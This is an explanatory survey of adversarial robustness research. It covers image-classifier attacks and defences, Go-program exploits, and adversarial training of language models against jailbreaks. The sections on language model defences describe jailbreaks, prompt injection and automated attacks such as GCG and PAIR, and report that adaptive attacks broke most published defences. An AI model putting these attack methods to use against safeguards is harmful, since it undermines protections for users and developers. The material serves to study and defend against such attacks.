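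Li and colleagues tracked the problem by using the loss gradient at the point where PGD stopped to estimate how much further the loss could rise. Suppose one input value may change by up to 8, the attack stops at a change of 3, and the loss is still rising by 0.2 per unit. The measure is then 0.2 × (8 − 3) = 1.0. It is zero if PGD stopped at a peak, or at the limit of the allowed change with the loss still rising outwards. In the inflated run, the measure rose sharply within an epoch, while PGD accuracy hardly moved. Some runs later recovered without intervention. They suggest adding random noise to the training images whenever the measure crosses a threshold.

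The problem was more common on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Even so, the small values of β in the earlier TRADES table are the risky ones, and the robust accuracies there were measured only with a PGD attack.

### AutoAttack

A poor choice of step size, number of steps or loss function for PGD can make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built AutoAttack from four attacks with fixed settings. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

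Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size:

1. Start with a step of 2ε, which is large enough to cross the whole perturbation set.
2. Check progress at set points, which for a run of 100 steps are step 22, step 41, step 57 and so on at shorter intervals.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change there.
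4. After halving, continue from the best point found so far.

The attack thus explores widely at first and then searches more finely around the best point. One version maximises cross-entropy. This can fail if a network's scores are very large. Suppose the scores for three classes are 10, 8 and 5, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all the scores by 100 never changes an answer, but the second class's probability falls to about e^(−200), which a computer using the usual 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient becomes exactly zero too. The other version uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

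DLR = −(correct score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For these scores it is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4, with or without the factor of 100. It is positive only when the network is wrong. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction, then checks whether that change is within the radius. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random patches of the image and keeps a change if it helps the attack. It makes up to 5,000 queries and never uses gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

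Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks with no random components. Its accuracy was lower than the published one for all but one network, where the difference was 0.03 points. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. The table shows why they wanted different kinds of attack. As well as two standard networks, it includes a k-winners-take-all network and one that Pang and colleagues published in 2020. All the figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10:

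| Network | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.5% | 59.4% | 53.1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

The measured robust accuracy of the well-tested networks fell by about three percentage points. On the network of Pang and colleagues, changing only the loss function in Auto-PGD reduced measured accuracy from 89.5% to 0.0%. FAB found no adversarial examples for the k-winners network, so accuracy under that attack stayed at the clean value of 79.3%. Square Attack reduced that network's accuracy the most.

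Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than the strongest possible one. For example, AutoAttack left one network using the k-winners defence with 18.5% accuracy, while the adaptive attack of Tramèr and colleagues left another with 0.16%.

### RobustBench and the risk of a fixed test

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set out the rules for their leaderboard. They admit only networks on which a standard attack should work:

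- The gradient with respect to the input must generally not be zero. Otherwise an attacker has to use weaker methods or design a special approximation.
- The same input must always give the same output. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and robust accuracy itself becomes harder to define.
- The network must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying an image, because differentiating through one is very hard or takes too much computation.

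These rules exclude some defences that might be useful. Croce and colleagues accept this because most uncertified defences that break the rules only make attacks harder to run. They plan to relax the rules if reliable standard tests become available.

Developers can also, without any dishonesty, adjust a defence until it resists a fixed test. If a group tries 50 variants and publishes the one with the best AutoAttack result, it may have picked a variant on which AutoAttack works badly. RobustBench therefore invites outside researchers to attack its entries, flags those for which AutoAttack may be unreliable, and lists the lowest known accuracy in a separate column. For the leading CIFAR-10 network in 2021, a stronger set of attacks lowered accuracy under attack only from 66.58% to 66.56%.

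Tramèr and colleagues think every defence needs its own attack. RobustBench partly disagrees, arguing that such adaptive attacks are too slow to run on everything and that a standard test is mostly accurate if the admission rules are strict enough. The evidence favours RobustBench for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Tramèr and colleagues have a stronger case on defences that add new components, where the large failures have occurred.

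### A check from 2026

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (July 2026) tested AutoAttack's figures with a different kind of attack, called minimum-norm, which looks for the smallest change that fools a network. If the smallest such change for an image is 5/255, the network is robust on that image at 4/255 but not at 6/255, so one run gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every radius.

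They started with seven such attacks and used 17 networks to decide how to divide a fixed number of queries between them, where a query is one forward or backward pass. At each stage, the program gave more queries to whichever attack improved the result most per query. They then tested the combinations on 13 other networks, using 1,000 images and up to 12,000 queries per image:

| Norm | Average accuracy compared with AutoAttack | Networks where the new attacks did at least as well |
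|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.6 points lower | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 1.5 points lower | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.2 points higher | 5 of 13 |

The ℓ2 improvement matters less for existing leaderboards than it seems to, because none of the 13 networks had been trained against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks. The group of 17 included four CIFAR-10 networks trained only against ℓ2 attacks, and their accuracies changed by at most 0.1 points. The best CIFAR-10 network in the ℓ∞ test had about 67.8% accuracy at 8/255 with either method. AutoAttack therefore seems to have been quite accurate for networks tested on the kind of attack they were trained against.

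The ranking is less reliable because it depends on the radius. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places as the radius changed. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking networks by the whole curve instead. All seven attacks use gradients, so they cannot replace Square Attack as a check for gradient masking.

### Language model defences

Researchers who defend language models have repeated many of these mistakes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, where someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads for its user. The defences ranged from extra instructions in the prompt to further training on known attacks.

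Developers had usually tested such defences on a fixed list of old attacks, or with general-purpose automated attacks and little computation. Nasr and colleagues adapted several automated methods to each defence and gave them plenty of computation. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although developers had originally reported success rates near zero for the majority. For two defences based on prompts, the success rate was as low as 1% with a fixed list of attacks and above 95% with an adaptive attack.

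Human testers matter much more for language models than for image classifiers. For images, a short program that follows gradients finds adversarial examples far better than a person could. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and skilled people often do better. No equivalent of AutoAttack exists yet for language models, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence of robustness unless the testers tried hard to break that particular defence.

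The study used each defence's own benchmark where possible, so its percentages cannot be compared across defences. It also did not measure how much effort an attacker needs. A defence that fails against a determined attacker may still stop casual misuse, but its developers would need to show that separately.

### Certified training

It is also possible to approach the inner maximum from above. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change can alter the network's answer on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with such a proof, so it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy:

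certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The lower bound from certification and the upper bound from attacks can be close. At a radius of 0.3, an MNIST network tested by Croce and Hein had 93.32% certified accuracy and 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so a stronger attack could lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.64 points.

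The usual training method is interval bound propagation. It replaces each input value with the range an opponent could give it, and works out the range of every unit, layer by layer. Take two inputs, a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, which the opponent can change by up to 0.1, and a unit that computes ReLU(2a − b):

- a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.2 and 0.4.
- The lowest value of 2a − b is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4.
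- The highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0.
- ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the unit's output lies between 0.4 and 1.0.

This range is exact for a single unit but becomes too wide when the network combines several units. Suppose another unit computes ReLU(a + b), which lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and the correct class's margin is the first unit minus the second plus 0.55. The interval method gives a lowest margin of 0.4 − 1.0 + 0.55 = −0.05, so it cannot rule out a wrong answer. But the first unit is lowest when a is 0.4 and the second is highest when a is 0.6, so no input can produce both values. The true lowest margin is 0.15, so the answer is safe.

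With two classes and the logistic loss, the true robust loss in this example is 0.62 and the interval loss is 0.72. An attack that reaches only a = 0.4 and b = 0.3 gives a loss of 0.53. Adversarial training lowers the attack loss, while certified training lowers the interval loss, which also trains the network to keep its ranges narrow.

After training, a verifier can tighten the bounds by dividing the problem into cases. If it splits the range of a into 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6, the lowest margins become 0.05 and 0.15. Both are positive, which proves the answer is safe. Each further split can double the number of cases, so an exact result may take far too long for a large network.

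### The cost of a guarantee

Pure interval training keeps the ranges so narrow that it limits what the network can learn. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes consistent findings that tighter bounds make training worse, contrary to expectation. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise.

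Most recent methods instead mix the two losses:

α · interval loss + (1 − α) · loss under attack

In the example above, α = 0.5 gives about 0.63, close to the true 0.62. In general, the mixture can be above or below the true loss, so it is no longer a guaranteed bound. This does not weaken the final certificates, because the verifier produces those after training and does not depend on the training loss.

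Melis and colleagues replace the attack part of the mixture with a comparison between two networks. They train the first with ordinary adversarial training, then train the second to give the same probabilities on attacked images as the first gives on clean ones, while the interval loss keeps the second network's ranges narrow. Certified accuracy was up to 5.4 points higher than when the second network was trained to match the first's internal features.

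Progress across the field has been slower than individual papers suggest. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that most papers report a single setting for each method, although the settings determine how much clean accuracy is traded for certified accuracy. They searched for the best settings across the whole range and found that many older methods had been poorly tuned. With better tuning, recent methods improved on them by much less, especially at large radii. No method was best throughout. SABR did better when clean accuracy was the priority, and the mixed loss above did better when certified accuracy was.

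Kaulen and colleagues also note that certified networks are generally far less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. The highest accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, is 75.28%. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large radii. Kaulen and colleagues found only small gains at such radii, which gives little reason to think the gap has closed. Part of the gap may arise because the verifier cannot prove all of a network's robustness, and part because attacks miss some adversarial examples.

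## Attacks outside the set that was trained on

Adversarial training prepares a network only for the changes in its perturbation set, and even a perfect result would guarantee nothing about other changes. The adaptive attacks described above stayed within the set, but real attackers have no reason to. When Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack their MNIST network, the rules let each pixel change by at most 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit and looked for the δ that minimises

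c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

Here f falls as the network's score for a wrong class rises relative to its score for the correct class, and stops falling once the wrong class leads by a chosen margin. The ℓ1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute changes, favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many.

Sharma and Chen built their examples on three undefended networks and then tried them on the defended one. With a margin of 30, 94.5% of the examples fooled the defended network. The largest change to any one pixel in an example averaged 0.97, almost the full range from black to white, but the changes to all 784 pixels added up to only 34. PGD needed a radius of 0.8 to raise its success rate to 99.9%, and its changes added up to 270.

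This shows that the ℓ∞ norm is a poor measure of how much an image has visibly changed, but it does not contradict the robustness that Mądry and colleagues reported at a radius of 0.3. Sharma and Chen say that their changes are barely visible, but their evidence is a set of sample images made with a margin of 10, at which only 39.9% of the attacks worked.

### Larger radii

The simplest way to widen the set is to increase ε. Sharma and Chen retrained the MNIST network with ε from 0.1 to 1.0. At 0.3 it had 98.2% clean accuracy and 91.1% accuracy under PGD. At 0.4 both fell to 11.35%, which is exactly the share of 1s among the test digits, so the network was probably predicting "1" every time.

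At a radius of 0.5 or more, no classifier could do better, because the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. But at 0.4, black pixels stay darker than white ones, so the collapse there looks more like a failure of training than a limit set by the data.

Training with a larger radius can also make a network less robust to other attacks. The first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) reported ℓ∞ training on 100 ImageNet classes. It scored each network against ℓ∞ attacks and six other kinds, including artificial fog and snow. The ℓ∞ score and the average score over the other attacks both rose with the radius up to 4/255. From 8/255, the ℓ∞ score kept rising but the average fell, so a developer who tested only ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen a radius too large for the other attacks.

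### Changes that no norm describes

A slight rotation changes most of an image's pixels by a lot, so the rotated image is usually far outside any small ℓ∞ set. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) tested CIFAR-10 networks on the worst combination of a rotation of up to 30 degrees and a shift of up to three pixels. A network trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but about 9% under rotations and shifts, hardly better than the 5.9% of an ordinary network. Training on rotations and shifts gave about 83% accuracy against them and 0.0% against ℓ∞ attacks.

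Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) later rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* around 19 attacks that no norm on the pixels describes. Each one runs PGD on the settings of an image effect instead of on the pixels. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness of individual snowflakes, and the glitch attack cuts the image into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar. The main benchmark uses eight of the attacks, at strengths that a study with human participants checked for recognisability. These are some of the ImageNet results:

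| Network and training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ PGD, 4/255 | Average over the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 radius 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

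Adversarial training gives weak and uneven protection against unfamiliar attacks. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 kept 23.9% accuracy when the attack overlaid a wood-grain pattern and 0.7% when it overlaid coloured polygons. DINOv2, which learned from a very large image collection and had no adversarial training, had the highest average accuracy.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline. On ResNet-50, its whole lead comes from one attack, which alters images in the compressed JPEG format (39.7% against 6.9%). The two kinds of training perform almost equally well against the other seven attacks.

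### A conflict between norms

Tramèr and Boneh prove that training on several sets at once, the obvious remedy, cannot always work. Their proof uses the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, which have one fairly reliable feature and many weak ones.

With the earlier numbers, an ℓ∞ opponent can reverse all 10,000 weak features but can barely move the reliable one. An ℓ1 opponent with a total budget of 2 can change the reliable feature from 1 to −1, but spending that budget on the weak features would only lower their average sum from 300 to 298. A classifier that relies on the weak features therefore withstands the ℓ1 opponent but fails against the ℓ∞ opponent, and one that relies on the reliable feature does the opposite.

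Combining the features does not help either:

1. The ℓ1 opponent takes a positive example and reverses its reliable feature. The weak features still look positive.
2. The ℓ∞ opponent takes a negative example and reverses its weak features, which now look positive too. The reliable feature still points to the negative class 95% of the time, exactly as in step 1.
3. The two kinds of altered example have the same distribution but different labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the classes exchanged.

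Every classifier is therefore wrong at least half the time, averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh prove a slightly weaker conflict between ℓ∞ changes and rotations. They caution that real data are far more complex, so the conflict may be avoidable in practice.

### Training on several sets

Tramèr and Boneh attack each training image once for every perturbation set. Their "max" strategy trains on the example with the highest loss, and their "avg" strategy trains on all of them. With ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the "max" network classified 61.1% of images correctly under both attacks. Networks trained on a single set had 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks, so combining the sets lowered accuracy by at least five points. The networks also reached 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, which suggests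 that more training data might narrow the gap.

A network that is robust to each set separately may not be robust to mixtures of them. An opponent might use half its budget on a rotation and half on pixel changes. When Tramèr and Boneh allowed such mixtures, the accuracy of networks trained on both sets fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10.

On MNIST, training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks led to gradient masking. The networks learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3, which is a good defence against small ℓ∞ changes. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can push a few pixels well past that threshold, but the gradient is zero until they cross it. Gradient-free attacks reduced accuracy to about 50%.

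Maini and colleagues fold all the norms into a single attack, called multi steepest descent:

1. Compute the gradient at the current δ.
2. For each norm, take the step that suits it. This is the gradient's sign for ℓ∞, the gradient itself, rescaled, for ℓ2, and the few pixels with the largest gradients for ℓ1. Then project the result onto that norm's set.
3. Compute the loss at each candidate, keep the one with the highest loss, and repeat.

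The "max" strategy compares the norms only after three complete attacks, whereas this method can switch between them at every step. Maini and colleagues tested networks with both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. An image counts towards the "all three" columns only if every attack fails on it:

| Training | MNIST, ℓ∞ | MNIST, all three | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
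| ℓ∞ only | 90.3% | 3.7% | 50.7% | 15.6% |
| "Max" | 51.0% | 42.1% | 44.9% | 34.9% |
| "Avg" | 65.2% | 34.9% | 42.5% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 62.7% | 58.4% | 48.0% | 47.0% |

The radii for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 were 0.3, 2.0 and 10 on MNIST, and 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, training a model to resist attacks in all three norms lowered its ℓ∞ accuracy by less than three points and its clean accuracy by about two. On MNIST, it lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 28 points, so the trade-off between norms depends heavily on the data and the radii.

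### Choosing among 21 attacks

Attacking every image in every way takes too much computation when the list of attacks is long. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, use one attack per update and treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines while playing them. They use 21 attacks, including three norms, blur, fog and colour changes. Each attack gets the score

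exp(α · reward) + √(2 ln(total updates) / updates with this attack)

The reward is higher if the loss under this attack has recently been falling, and if using the attack seems to lower the losses under the others. The square root term raises the scores of attacks that have been used less often. After 2,000 updates, with zero reward, an attack used 200 times scores 1.28 and one used 20 times scores 1.87. If both have equal weight, the second is about one and a half times as likely to be chosen next.

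Wang and colleagues started from networks that had already had adversarial training with a single norm, and trained them for ten more epochs. The robust accuracies below are weighted averages over the 21 attacks:

| Further training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | SVHN, robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 33.5% | 40.2% | – |
| One attack at random | 84.6% | 51.4% | 55.9% | 40 minutes |
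| One attack chosen by the bandit | 85.3% | 51.8% | 57.8% | 40 minutes |
| All attacks, reconciling their gradients | 84.4% | 52.1% | 57.6% | 797 minutes |

Adding the attacks to training mattered much more than how they were chosen. The bandit's lead over random choice on CIFAR-10 is about as large as the variation between runs, though it is clearer on SVHN. An average is a much easier standard than the "all three" columns above, because an image misclassified under one attack can still count as correct under the other 20. The networks were tested on the same 21 attacks they trained on, so the results don't measure how they would handle a new one.

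A few other methods did better on attacks not used in training. Kaufmann and colleagues combined ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10 with PixMix, which mixes other pictures into the training images. This raised average accuracy over the benchmark attacks from 41.4% to 47.4% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. They also report that training on a union of norms raised the average from 21.4% to 51.1%. The size of that gain is doubtful, because elsewhere they give 45.8% for ℓ2 training, apparently with the same network design. In the first version of the paper, training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together took twice the computation of ℓ2 training and raised the score on other attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9.

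### The Go experiments

Go is in some ways an easier test than image classification, because the rules limit what an opponent can do and the best programs play far better than any human. Researchers in 2023 still trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source program, although amateurs could beat that opponent easily. The opponent used a cyclic attack, letting KataGo surround some of its stones with a ring and then capturing the ring. A human in KataGo's position can stop this by capturing the stones inside the ring first.

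In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new opponents against each. These opponents could query the defended program's network but not see its weights.

As a first defence, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's practice games from hand-made cyclic positions, beginning in December 2022. The defended program withstood the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new cyclic opponent and another that used a different trick. In this "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones and cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The developer added both kinds of position to the training data, but another cyclic opponent, which used a larger ring, beat the updated program.

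For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an opponent and training the program, for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95% of its games against each opponent it trained on, and the final version beat all the earlier ones.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the weakness. The new program played at the level of top human professionals.

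New opponents beat all three. In the table, visits measure how much the defended program searches before each move, and 64 are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level. The last column compares the computation used to train the opponent with that used to train the program:

| Defended program | New opponent | Visits | Opponent's wins | Opponent's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
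| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is high because the transformer had little training, and most of the opponent's computation went into the earlier opponent it started from.

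The nine rounds did make attacks harder. The separately trained opponent won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 visits, and further training hardly helped. But the defence seems to have weakened ordinary play, because the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the defended version.

### Patching or widening

These failures may mean that adversarial training protects only against the attacks used in training. The best evidence for this comes from Go, where nearly all the successful opponents used some version of the ring. People find the versions equally easy to stop, but the programs had to learn to stop each one almost from scratch. The failures on mixtures of rotations and pixel changes also support this interpretation, since the networks had already been trained on both kinds of change.

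The alternative explanation is that the sets of attacks used in training were too narrow and that wider ones would work. The image experiments support this up to a point. In the first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, ℓ2 training raised the average score on other attacks from 14.0 to 50.7, with gains even against snow and warping, which have little in common with ℓ2 noise. Maini and colleagues trained against attacks in three norms on CIFAR-10 with a small loss in performance. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, because defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so faster ways of finding attacks would allow many more rounds.

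The case for widening the set of attacks used in training is fairly good when developers can list the kinds of change in advance, but much weaker against an opponent who is free to look for whatever the list left out. In Go, the opponents in training found only a few of the winning strategies, and a wider set would not have fixed that because they could already make any legal move.

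## Adversarial training of language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but nobody can list in advance every way a user might make one. Users may try to jailbreak a model by adding a string of meaningless characters to the request, placing it in a story, translating it or spreading it over several messages. In adversarial training, developers search for such prompts while training the model and teach it to refuse them too.

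### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Replacing one token can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a jailbreak may share hardly any words with the plain request behind it. A small radius around a text would therefore include texts that should get different answers and leave out most jailbreaks.

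Gradients are also harder to use, because there is nothing halfway between the tokens "open" and "close". With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt. A search program can use the gradient only to suggest which tokens to swap, and then has to run the model on many candidates. Other attacks have a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly. Both approaches take far more computation than a few PGD steps.

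A language model can refuse any request, whereas an image classifier must choose a class for every image. A model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak, just as a digit classifier that always outputs "1" resists every perturbation. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless developers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

### A safety loss and a utility loss

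Training programs therefore minimise two losses together. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study a common version. Each safety example contains a harmful request, a harmful answer and a safe answer. Each utility example contains an ordinary request and a good answer. The total loss is

α · average of ln [ p(harmful answer) / p(safe answer) ] − average of ln p(good answer)

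The first average is over attacked requests, and the second is over ordinary, unaltered ones. The term p(answer) is the probability that the model gives that answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The opponent changes each harmful request to make the harmful answer as probable as possible.

The weight α sets the balance between safety and utility. The safety loss has no minimum, because the probability of the harmful answer can always fall further. With α = 0.5, lowering that probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers the total loss by 1.15. This would offset a fall in the probability of a good ordinary answer from 50% to 16%, a large loss of utility for a small gain in safety. Training programs therefore cut off the safety loss once it is low enough.

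### Tokens, embeddings and activations

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *HarmBench* (2024), was the first method of this kind. It searches over tokens, keeping a pool of attack prompts that it improves as the model changes instead of starting again at each update. The search still took a lot of computation, so later that year Xhonneux and colleagues moved the attack to embeddings in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*.

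An embedding is the list of numbers that the model's first layer substitutes for a token. Embeddings can change by any amount, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), the opponent can move each embedding in a harmful request by up to ε in Euclidean distance. In Fu and Wang's experiments, CAT took only 13 to 16 minutes for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, partly because they trained small added modules instead of all the weights.

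Xhonneux and colleagues also proposed CAPO, which needs no utility data. It trains the model to prefer the safe answer to the harmful one, and measures this preference relative to the original model's probabilities. The comparison is meant to keep the trained model close to the original.

Latent adversarial training adds an adversarial vector to the activations of an intermediate layer. Casper and colleagues (2024) developed it to address failures that developers cannot foresee, and they choose the vector to raise the training loss. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) instead choose it to elicit a particular harmful answer to each request. MixAT, by Dékány and colleagues (2025), both rewords harmful requests and perturbs embeddings, and takes about as long as CAT.

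### Why perturbed embeddings help against real prompts

In practice, CAT helps against typed jailbreaks. It is not obvious why, because a perturbed embedding usually matches no token, so users cannot type it. Fu and Wang offer an explanation based on a much simpler model.

Their model is a linear transformer, a simplified version of the network behind most language models. It receives N examples of inputs and outputs from an unknown linear function, and has to predict the output for one more input. The examples take the place of a prompt. In training, the opponent can move the embedding of every example by up to ε. In testing, another opponent changes the last M examples themselves by up to ρ, like a jailbreak that adds text to the end of a request. Fu and Wang prove that the error under the second attack is at most a constant plus a term proportional to

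(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε in training lowers this bound, even though the test attack changes inputs instead of embeddings.

However, the same formulas show that adversarial training makes the model less accurate by shrinking its predictions towards zero. With one-dimensional inputs of variance 1 and many examples, the trained model predicts the right answer multiplied by σ²/(σ² + ε²). If σ is 1, this factor is 1 without adversarial training, 0.5 with ε = 1 and 0.1 with ε = 3. The model becomes harder to mislead partly because its prediction depends less on the examples, which somewhat resembles over-refusal. The theorem also replaces the adversarial loss with a simpler upper bound, and it covers linear regression, which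 is very different from conversation. It helps explain why CAT works but gives little guidance on how large ε should be in a real model.

### ER-CAT

The bound is also lower when the singular values are similar. With ε = 0.5, two singular values of 1 make the fraction in the formula 1.9, while values of 2 and 0.5 make it about 130. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to the CAT loss:

β · Σ(σᵢ − average σ)²

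They call the resulting method ER-CAT (embedding-regularised CAT). The table gives the success rate of GCG, an automated search for tokens to add to a request. The win rate is the share of ordinary requests on which a judge prefers the model's answer to that of an older reference model:

| Model | GCG success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
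| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT greatly reduced attack success, but every model became much less useful. Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better balance between robustness and usefulness. The Vicuna and Llama-2 results support this, but Llama-3.1's win rate fell by another 16 points with almost no gain against GCG. Fu and Wang do not mention this in their discussion of the results. On Vicuna, ER-CAT also raised the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt, from 7.8% to 16.0%.

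It is also unclear how much the new penalty contributed. ER-CAT used α = 0.1, while CAT used α = 0.5, so the safety loss had a fifth of the weight in ER-CAT. This difference alone could explain why Vicuna and Mistral kept more of their usefulness. Changing β between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect, and the main experiments do not include CAT with α = 0.1. ER-CAT added roughly 1.5 to 3.5 minutes to training.

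### More weight for the hardest requests

CAT gives all harmful requests the same weight, so a few that remain easy to exploit barely affect the average loss. WARDEN, Zhang and colleagues' method for applying f-divergence reweighting to language models, gives those requests more weight. As in Birrell and Ebrahimi's reweighting with the KL divergence, each request's weight is proportional to exp(loss/T). Suppose three requests have losses of 1, 1 and 4. The request with a loss of 4 gets 58% of the weight when T = 3 and 91% when T = 1.

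The best version recalculates T for every minibatch. On Mistral-7B trained with CAPO, average attack success was 44.1% without reweighting and 20.6% with this version. Learning T gradually alongside the model's parameters gave 36.9%, and one fixed value of T gave 53.6%, worse than no reweighting. Letting the weights on requests become too unequal also made the model less robust, perhaps because training concentrated on very few requests.

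WARDEN leaves the attack unchanged, so developers can add it to CAT, CAPO or MixAT. These are the results for Zephyr-7B, averaged over four kinds of attack:

| Training | Average attack success | GCG success | Score on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 77.5% | 100% |
| CAT | 7.5% | 22.5% | 90% |
| CAT + WARDEN | 3.9% | 12.5% | 100% |
| CAPO | 22.6% | 22.5% | 97.5% |
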